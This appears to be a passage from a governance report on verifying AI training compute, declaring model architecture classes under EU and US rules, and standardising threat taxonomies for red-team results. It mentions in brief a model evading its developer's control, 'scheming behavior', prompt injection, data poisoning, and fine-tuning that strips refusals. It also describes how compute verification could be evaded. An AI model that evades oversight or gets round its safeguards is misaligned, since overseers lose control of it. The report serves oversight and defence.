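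Disguising the rhythm of the power draw makes detection less reliable, but in small-scale tests the most effective disguise also made training much less efficient. The main weakness of the evidence is that all the power recordings were simulated. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

### On-chip counters

AI chips already contain counters that engineers use to find inefficient programs. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, estimate utilisation from two readings:

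utilisation ≈ (fraction of cycles in which the matrix units are active) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The counters provide the data needed to calculate utilisation, which a cloud bill does not show. For example, if the matrix units are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80 per cent of its maximum, utilisation is 40 per cent.

In controlled tests, the estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation once corrected for padding, the extra work a chip does when a matrix doesn't fit its hardware neatly. For a run at 40 per cent utilisation, a 2-point error would change the compute total by 5 per cent, well within the EU's 30 per cent margin.

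The match was looser on 608 real training jobs, where the correlation with the figures from the developers' own software was 0.78. Some of the mismatch came from errors in that software. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54 per cent utilisation when the counters showed 26 per cent, because it had miscounted the operations in a mixture-of-experts model. A developer that relied on it would have declared, in good faith, at least twice the correct FLOP.

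Counter totals include recomputation and padding, so a verifier has to adjust them before comparing them with a legal threshold. Counters are also poor protection against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option for on-chip metering.

An estimator calibrated on runs of known size can also infer FLOP from a chip's power readings. One experimenter tested this on two Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip, by calibrating several estimators on two-thirds of 88 small language-model configurations and trying them on the rest. A simple formula that used only power had a median error of 12.9 per cent. A small neural network that also used memory activity and traffic between the chips reduced this to 10.4 per cent. Workloads designed to mislead the estimators made them less accurate. A real data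 centre would need its own calibration.

A tamper-resistant meter would require new hardware. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

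### A guarantee processor

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a second processor next to each AI chip to keep a record of its work. They call the design flexHEG. To count FLOP across a data centre, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.
2. Data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which checks them and keeps a tally.
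3. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange signed messages and combine their tallies.
4. They sign a statement that training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total.
5. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its signing key.

For Model M's pre-training, each of the 10,000 guarantee processors would count about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together they could sign a statement that the run used less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The system would have to avoid double counting and carry the tally forward if the developer moved the weights to other chips and continued training.

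The design could also help rule out undeclared training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of devices could prove that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a given limit. The proof would cover only chips with guarantee processors, so a developer could still train in secret on older chips.

Replacing those chips would take years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. This gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Adding a guarantee processor to existing chips, perhaps by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but an attacker could separate the processor from the chip more easily.

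Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. They want the processor's design to be open source because all sides would have to trust it, along with the enclosure and the processor's supply chain. It is also unclear how much the chips would slow down if all their traffic had to pass through another processor.

### Network taps and partial recomputation

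The chips in a large training run have to exchange results at every step. A network tap is a device that copies this traffic as it passes between them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a verifier could use taps without seeing the developer's secrets:

1. The taps compute signed hashes of the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the traffic itself.
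2. Later, the verifier chooses some of the records at random.
3. The developer loads them into an isolated computer, which confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the work that supposedly produced them.
4. The computer releases only a result that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work matched.

Once the verifier has confirmed the size of the model and the number of tokens in each step, it can calculate the FLOP. Suppose Model M's pre-training had 1.5 million steps of 10 million tokens each. By the 6PD formula, each step took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If 1 per cent of the recorded steps were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

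1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Repeating 300 steps would take about 100 H100s a little over a day, or 0.02 per cent of the original computation.

Random sampling is good at exposing widespread falsification but can easily miss a single long omission. If the developer left a month of training out of its records, the remaining steps might all pass verification. The verifier would have to notice that the taps had recorded a month of traffic that matched no declared work.

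Repeating inference also takes little compute. The same paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), estimates that checking 50 random batches a day takes about three server processors.

A pessimistic case, with 500 batches of very long texts, would need about 275. The smaller sample takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind OpenRouter, a service that passes roughly 2 trillion tokens a day to various companies' models.

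Taps don't require new AI chips, but guards and inspectors have to make sure nobody bypasses the taps with an extra cable. Cankaya would have each side use devices it made itself and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. Hardware errors will occasionally cause some mismatches, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch before anyone treats it as cheating.

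### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could confirm the same facts without an isolated computer that both sides trust. By one estimate, proving every calculation in a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a blueprint from June 2026, propose proving only random samples:

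1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training data, the architecture and the starting weights, and commits to a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results. Network taps installed by an auditor hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer runs them again.
4. A program proves that the repeated values match the hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct.
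5. Each proof updates a running FLOP total, which must stay below the declared maximum.

Small samples are enough to catch errors that affect many values. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a set of results were wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 numbers would miss every error is about 10⁻²⁰.

The full system does not exist. Its projected overhead is 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. Chips normally add numbers in varying orders, and rounding then causes tiny differences. Preventing these differences slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The projection depends on the same percentages holding for a model almost 60 times larger, trained on thousands of chips. It also depends on better code reducing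 the overhead of hashing from the current 1.6 to 3.3 per cent to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which nobody has done. Model M is 200,000 times larger than that. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also need a faster way to make the attention calculations repeatable and a reliable way to match network traffic to the calculations that produced it.

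The blueprint covers only the pre-training of dense models. This suits Model M's original run, but the blueprint would need to be extended to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Reinforcement learning is a serious omission because it has contributed so much to recent models' capabilities.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research or speculative. The table uses those ratings where they exist.

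| Method | What it can help check | Readiness | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Upper limit on a declared run | Deployable now | The cloud company |
| Workload classifiers | Undeclared training at known sites | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, near-term otherwise | The chips' readings, or an outside sensor |
| Power meters | Undeclared training at known sites | Deployable now for rough detection | The meter and its wiring |
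| Existing on-chip counters | FLOP in a declared run | Nvidia already uses them to monitor efficiency | The operator's software and firmware |
| Guarantee processor | Declared and undeclared training on equipped chips | Needs research | The enclosure, the processor and its supply chain |
| Network taps and recomputation | Declared and undeclared training at tapped sites | Needs research, according to Baker and colleagues | Physical security, and computers for the checks |
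| Zero-knowledge proofs | FLOP in a declared run of dense pre-training | Projected for mid-2029 | The network taps and the proof software |

Ansari observes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it has much more power over a developer than a government has over a rival state. The EU's AI Office could compare Model M's declared figure with the developer's cloud bills and counter logs, which should expose an accidental error of a factor of two. It could also require the developer to keep those records, and punish it for falsifying them.

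### Would accurate totals be enough?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think strong verification is possible within 36 months on chips that developers already use, whereas they expect specially designed chips to take six to ten years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, although it is unclear how well they would work.

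Cankaya also favours existing hardware and wants a system that states could install in weeks or months. But Cankaya argues that a model's total training FLOP, or the share of computing that goes to training, is too coarse a measure for an agreement between rivals. Such an agreement might require states to register every model, test it before use, or keep it out of covert influence campaigns. A state could break all these rules without exceeding a FLOP limit. Cankaya therefore wants the taps to capture enough evidence to identify every forward pass, including which chips ran it and when.

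That would be much more intrusive, and whether states need it depends on what they agree to. If a treaty only limits training compute, they don't need records of what people asked a model. They still need to measure compute precisely enough for the limit they choose. Under the best conditions in the power-meter study, a data centre with 10,000 H100s might hide about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is enough to defeat the ban at 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. At that rate, the data centre would need more than 50 years to reach the 10²⁷ at which *A Narrow Path* would ban training, but a state that could combine the hidden capacity of 100 such data centres would need only about six months.

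Verification can deter violations without catching every one. Cankaya points out that a state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of exposure may deter it if the consequences are severe. Ansari likewise recommends aiming to make hardware tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible.

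## Architecture class: declaring what kind of model was trained

No compute regime has a settled list of architecture classes. In the EU, developers describe a model's architecture in their own words, and the American state laws don't require them to describe it at all. Model M's developer could write "dense transformer" in the second row of its record, but no official list defines either word.

An architecture class is a coarse description of the kind of model and of its inputs and outputs. To be worth collecting, each part should affect something a regulator does, such as checking the compute figure, choosing a threshold or deciding whether an earlier model's safety tests still apply. These dimensions seem to meet that standard:

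| Dimension | What the developer would declare | What a regulator would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Dense or mixture-of-experts | Choosing which parameters go into the compute formula |
| Size | Total and active parameters | Checking the compute figure, and estimating what hardware a copy needs |
| Network design | Transformer, diffusion, recurrent or a mixture | Deciding whether the usual formula works |
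| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio, video or other data | Applying the EU's 10²³ FLOP test |
| Breadth | General-purpose or specialised, and the main kinds of training data | Applying rules for general-purpose or biological models |
| Reasoning | Whether the model writes it out as readable text | Deciding whether tests that rely on reading it still work |

### Total and active parameters

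Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts in a layer, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used to process a given token are called its active parameters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 13 billion, but a computer running the model has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

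Suppose Model M's developer also trains Model S, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a real model, Kimi K2, is about this size. Model S trains on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as Model M. The 6PD formula gives very different results depending on which parameters the developer includes:

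Active: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Total: 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two figures. The lower figure is correct because the chips run only the experts that the router selects. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) calls counting only active parameters the standard compute model, and Erben and colleagues count the same way.

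The official instructions are easy to misread, though. The European Commission offers the formula for "some dense" language models and defines P as the *total* number of parameters, so a developer that overlooked the word "dense" would declare 31 times too much compute for Model S. The same annex describes a more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass and gives the right answer.

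A regime also has to define "active". *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts only the experts that the router chooses, leaving out attention and any shared experts that process every token. If the omitted parts made up 10 billion of Model S's 32 billion active parameters, this definition would give 22 billion. The compute figure would then fall to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an error larger than the Commission's 30 per cent margin allows.

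Experts can also differ in size, in which case the number of active parameters varies from token to token. A workable definition would be the average number of parameters used to process a training token, including those in attention, the router and shared experts.

The correct FLOP count may still understate what a mixture-of-experts model can do. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2 70B, a dense model with more than five times as many active parameters. If the same ratio held for Model S, it would perform like a dense model of about 170 billion parameters, which would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same tokens. This is a rough guess from one pair of old models, but it gives a regulator good reason to know that Model S is a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission could still designate Model S as a systemic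 risk. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Commission's criteria include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset as well as compute.

Total parameters determine how much hardware someone would need to run a stolen or published copy. At 16 bits per parameter, Model S takes up 2 terabytes and fills the memory of 25 H100 chips. Model M would fit on five, even though it does about six times as much arithmetic per token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding more experts raises memory costs but barely changes compute. A developer could therefore double a model's total parameters with almost no effect on its declared FLOP.

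### Diffusion and recurrent designs

The 6PD formula assumes that each token passes through each active parameter once. A recurrent network reuses its parameters, and if it sends every token through the same layers four times, training takes roughly four times as much compute as the formula gives. Erben and colleagues point out that some image-recognition networks apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so their compute depends on the size of the picture.

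Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image or other output, usually over many small steps. The European Commission estimated the training compute for its example of a 1-billion-parameter image diffusion model from hardware use instead. It calculated about 10²³ FLOP from 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, assuming 50 per cent utilisation. If a developer declares a diffusion or recurrent design, a verifier should ask for the number of operations per training example before using the formula.

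### Inputs, outputs and specialised models

The Commission's 10²³ FLOP test for general-purpose models also depends on what a model outputs. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A chess program or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall outside the test because of its outputs.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends on the range of tasks it can do. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the test because it produces text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it turns out to be able to do many different things.

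Breadth depends more on training data than on network design. The same transformer could learn from web pages or from protein sequences. One trained on protein sequences with 10²⁴ FLOP would have used ten times the revoked American order's threshold for biological models, but it would probably fall outside the EU test because protein sequences aren't language. To apply a rule like the American one, a regulator would need to know what share of the training data was biological, not just that the model was a transformer.

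### What EU developers have to document

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template that developers may use to meet their documentation duties, recommends about 20 words on architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. That answer would fit Model M, Model S and most other leading language models. Another field has room for about 100 words on the main design choices.

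The form is more precise about size. The AI Office can obtain the total number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, which for Model M would be 100 billion to 500 billion. The form also has fields for the types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, but no field for the number of active parameters.

The AI Office could work out the number of active parameters from the inference compute that developers report for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For Model S, that would be about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Dividing by 100,000 tokens and by 2 FLOP per parameter gives 32 billion active parameters. It would be simpler to add a field for active parameters and use the inference figure to check it.

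Companies that have signed the Code of Practice provide more information about their systemic-risk models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's rules for these models, the Model Report includes a high-level description of the architecture and of how the model differs from the company's others. The company must also keep a detailed description for at least ten years in case the AI Office requests it. If a new architecture materially improves efficiency or capabilities, the report should summarise that too, which could help the AI Office notice that capable models are starting to fall below its compute threshold.

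### Reusing an earlier model's tests

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a developer skip some outside scrutiny of a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The Code applies this comparison separately to each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

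The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. It is presumed to know enough about its own models, but about a competitor's only if it has all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

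The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in "relevant architectural details", that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

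A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to commission independent evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office a routine update every six months. The developer still has to justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

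The Code doesn't define which architectural details are relevant. Changing from a dense design to mixture-of-experts wouldn't automatically disqualify Model S from a comparison with Model M, but the developer would have to consider whether the change could increase the risk. A change in how the model reasons seems more important. If evaluators judged Model M safe partly by reading its written reasoning, and its successor did most of its reasoning internally without writing it out, those results would not carry over, even if both models were dense transformers with the same benchmark scores. The Code gives a less readable chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) as an example of something to report to the AI Office.

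A shared architecture class is weak evidence that two models are equally safe, because fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without changing its architecture.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause as broad and as one of several that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. Its breadth could become a problem over a series of releases, because the Code doesn't explicitly require the reference model to have been independently tested. A developer might compare each new model with the previous one and disregard a minor gain in capability each time. After ten releases, the gains could add up to a material difference without an outsider having tested any of the models. Requiring developers to compare every new model with one that outsiders had tested would close this gap.

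### Hybrids, merged models, adapters and systems

A single label poorly describes a model that combines transformer layers with recurrent ones, or dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. The developer could list the layer types and declare the average number of operations per training token, which a verifier can use without classifying the model.

Models that handle several kinds of data raise a similar difficulty. A developer might train separate text and image models and join them, train one model on both, or add image-processing parts to a text model and freeze some of its parameters. All three could have the same label, "text and images in, text out". Erben and colleagues would add up the compute of separately trained parts but count a jointly trained model once, so a verifier needs to know how the developer built the model.

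A record needs a list of parent models because the architecture class doesn't show whether a model was made by merging others. Averaging the weights of two dense transformers, for example, produces another dense transformer of the same size. The EU form has a field for parent models, but only for those already on the market. A developer that merged two unreleased models could leave the field blank, although the compute used to train both would count towards the total.

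An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a larger model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. If a customer added a 1-billion-parameter adapter to Model M, the combination would have 201 billion parameters and still be a dense transformer. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the customer would have to document only the adapter even if it became a provider, so readers would need Model M's record to understand the customer's.

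Systems made of several models are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains ten specialised models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and writes a program that sends every question to the most suitable one. Each model is below the EU threshold, but training all ten took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not add the figures, because routing questions between models doesn't change any parameters. If the developer had trained the ten as experts within one model, all of that compute would have counted.

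The Commission has taken a stricter approach to AI systems in sensitive areas such as employment and border control. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and regulators assess a system split into parts as a whole to prevent circumvention (Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the draft). These guidelines classify systems by intended use, so they don't settle how to count training compute. To count it, a regime could treat parts that share parameters or were trained together as one model. Every other model would have its own record, listing any models it normally works with.

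### Declaring a class without revealing the design

Developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues think these details are usually more sensitive than how efficiently a company uses its chips.

A coarse public label reveals the least but is often too vague to check anything against. Model M's label might be "dense transformer, 100 billion to 500 billion parameters". With 15 trillion training tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 9 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the label doesn't show whether the model is above the EU threshold.

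In a confidential filing, the developer gives the regulator exact figures and publishes none. The EU already works this way. Its AI Office must give a legal basis for each request and ask only for what it strictly needs, and officials who receive the information must protect trade secrets. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The developer has to trust the regulator's staff and computer security, and that trust would be much harder to establish between rival states.

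A developer can also publish a hash of a detailed specification and keep the specification private until an inspector needs it. The specification may still be false. If it contained only a few standard entries, a competitor could also hash every plausible combination until one matched. Adding a long random number to the specification before hashing it prevents this guessing.

A zero-knowledge proof could connect the private specification to the training run. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only the specification's hash, though outsiders could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The design covers only dense models so far, so an auditor couldn't use it to check whether Model S has 32 billion active parameters.

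For a domestic regulator, the best choice at present is probably a confidential filing and a published hash. The filing lets the regulator check the figures, and the hash prevents the developer from quietly replacing the specification after an incident.

### Is the field redundant?

A regulator can estimate training compute from hardware records without knowing the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because it is simple and protects trade secrets. A regulator can also test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its design. On this view, declaring the architecture exposes valuable information for little benefit.

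However, the hardware method depends on architecture more than it appears to. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they use the wrong number of active parameters, the hardware estimate will be wrong too. Somebody would notice if they used Model S's total parameters, because the result would be an impossible utilisation of more than 1,000 per cent. An error of a factor of two is easier to miss, as with the miscounted mixture-of-experts job that Pedersen and colleagues found. On-chip counters avoid this mistake, but few regulators could obtain their readings today.

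Hardware records also don't show whether a model generates language or people can read its reasoning. Tests can reveal both, but a regulator needs to know what the model outputs before deciding which rules apply, and a developer that wants to reuse old tests has to explain what has changed.

The objection does succeed against broad labels. "Transformer" describes so many models that a regulator can do little with it, whereas parameter counts, output types and parent models all affect a calculation or a decision. Model M's entry could be short:

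| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Architecture class | Dense transformer; 200 billion parameters, all active; text in, text out; general-purpose; reasoning written out as text; no parent models |

A verifier can recalculate the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training from this entry and the number of training tokens, which the EU form also includes.

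## What a standard threat taxonomy would contain

The third row of Model M's record is for red-team results, which describe what happened when testers tried to make the model cause or assist harm. A regulator can compare these results between models only if developers test for the same things. If one company tests whether its model helps people build biological weapons and another tests whether its model writes insults, both could truthfully report that their testers found nothing serious. A threat taxonomy is a fixed list of defined threats that every developer would have to test for.

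### Attacks, harmful content and severe harms

Existing AI threat and risk taxonomies cover different subjects. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, and NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list attacks *on* AI systems, such as data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and prompt injection (writing text that overrides the model's instructions). AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists 12 categories of harmful content, including hate, self-harm and violent crime. Laws and company safety policies list severe harms that a model could cause or assist, such as a biological attack.

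*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks and harmful content into one framework. It lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and, separately, 25 categories of harmful content. Chang, Saade and colleagues judged that ATLAS doesn't cover harmful content at all and that NIST's list covers it partly. They chose the seven criteria for the comparison, so it is unsurprising that only their own framework got full marks on all of them.

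A compute regime mainly needs the list of severe harms, because it uses training compute to find unusually capable models, and less capable models can also write hate speech. The EU's AI Act also ties systemic risk to capability, defining it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

The regime also needs a list of attacks to make sense of test results. If Model M refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, a regulator would want to know whether the testers simply made the requests or also tried to get around the model's safeguards. A report could name the harm from one list and the attack technique from another, for example "cyber offence, attempted by direct prompt injection". The regime could reuse the technique identifiers in existing attack lists.

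### What the severe-harm lists include

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must always assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for these risks.

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. The definition, in the copy of California's SB 53 published by AGORA, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

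- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act use the same numbers, but the draft would let the government block a model only for risks on a shorter list, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

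| Harm | EU Code | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AEGIS Act (draft), power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | As in the states, plus help with a "cyber weapon" | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
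| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | As a source of other risks | No | No | No |
| Minimum severity | No number | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion, and imminent |

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in every column, but the wording for cyberattacks differs enough to change which attacks are covered. Suppose a criminal group used Model M to find a flaw in a hospital network's software, then planned and directed the attack itself. The state definitions probably wouldn't cover this, even if hundreds of patients died, because humans were in charge throughout. The EU Code would cover it, since its definition includes making sophisticated attacks easier for malicious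 people. The FRONTIER Act might cover it, but the definitions in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives don't include "cyber weapon".

The clearest disagreement is over manipulation. The EU Code defines it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. A model could swing an election this way without killing anyone or damaging property, so such a case would fall outside the American definitions even if their lists included manipulation. Companies have disagreed too. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to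 its own framework five months later.

Automated AI research is harder to classify because it causes no direct harm, but it could produce more capable models faster than anybody can test them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names it as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside biological, cyber and loss-of-control risk, and the company's June 2026 framework has the same four. Its draft bill includes a power to block models, but that power covers only the other three. The EU Code lists automated research among the capabilities that could lead to other risks. This seems the better approach because a regulator can then require a test for it without having to show how many people it might kill.

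The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also exclude information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. Model M's developer could therefore defend a dangerous answer by showing that it appears in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. To apply this rule, testers need to compare what people can do using the model with what they can do using books and a search engine.

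A much broader list is possible. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would look for threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and economic competition. A test of the model alone probably couldn't measure its effect on competition, which depends on who owns the model and how they sell it.

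### A full entry for cyber offence

A heading such as "cyber offence" is too vague to test. One company could give its model a quiz about computer security while another had it attack a realistic copy of a company network, and both could file the results under the same heading. A full entry would specify who the attacker is, what the model contributes and which result would matter. Here is one for Model M's record, with invented severity levels and an invented trigger:

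| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CY-1, taxonomy version 1.0 |
| Threat | A criminal group uses the model to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Actor and resources | About ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the target |
| Capability | Finding unknown software flaws, turning them into working attacks, and carrying out long operations |
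| Steps from model to harm | Get access to the model; find a flaw; build an attack; enter the target; spread to other systems; shut down an essential service |
| Severity | Level 3 of 3: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Test | Skilled teams attack a simulated infrastructure network, some with the model and some without it, with the model's safeguards turned off |
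| Result that triggers action | Teams with the model succeed at least twice as often as teams without it, or the model succeeds alone in any attempt |
| Safeguards assumed | None in the capability test. At release: refusal of dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts, and weights protected from this same actor |

The description of the actor comes from the EU Code's glossary, which uses it for the outside attackers a company should be able to keep away from its model weights. It works equally well for people who might misuse the model. A beginner with a laptop would need a separate entry, because the same model could make a beginner far more dangerous while adding little to what ten professionals can already do. A model attacking without human direction would also need its own entry.

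Listing the steps shows where the model's help would matter. Suppose that a group working without AI has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of the four steps from finding a flaw to spreading through other systems. Its chance of completing all four is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 per cent.

If Model M made finding a flaw certain but didn't help with any other step, the overall chance of success would double to 12.5 per cent. If it instead raised the chance of success at every step to 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 41 per cent. A test that measured only how well the model finds flaws would miss its help with the other steps. Testers would also need to score each step separately, because at a 6 per cent success rate, 20 teams working without the model would produce only about one success in total.

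The severity field describes the harm a threat could cause, not the result of the test. Level 2 could cover attacks that cause more than $10 million in damage or seriously injure anyone, and level 1 anything smaller. Regulators could then collect results on threats that fall well short of the legal definition of a catastrophe.

Fixing the trigger in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. It would also go further than the laws in force. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the EU Code requires companies to define "systemic risk tiers", but both let the company choose the cutoffs. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and reach opposite conclusions, without either breaking its own rules.

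The test runs with safeguards off because safeguards can fail. The Code lists the removal of a model's guardrails and the theft of its weights among the possible sources of risk, and a thief who runs a copy on his own computers isn't subject to account monitoring. Deciding what to do next also depends on the assumptions about release. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company wants the government to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A court would need evidence of both. If Model M's developer later published the weights, the entry would need a new assessment even if the capability result stayed the same.

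### New threats

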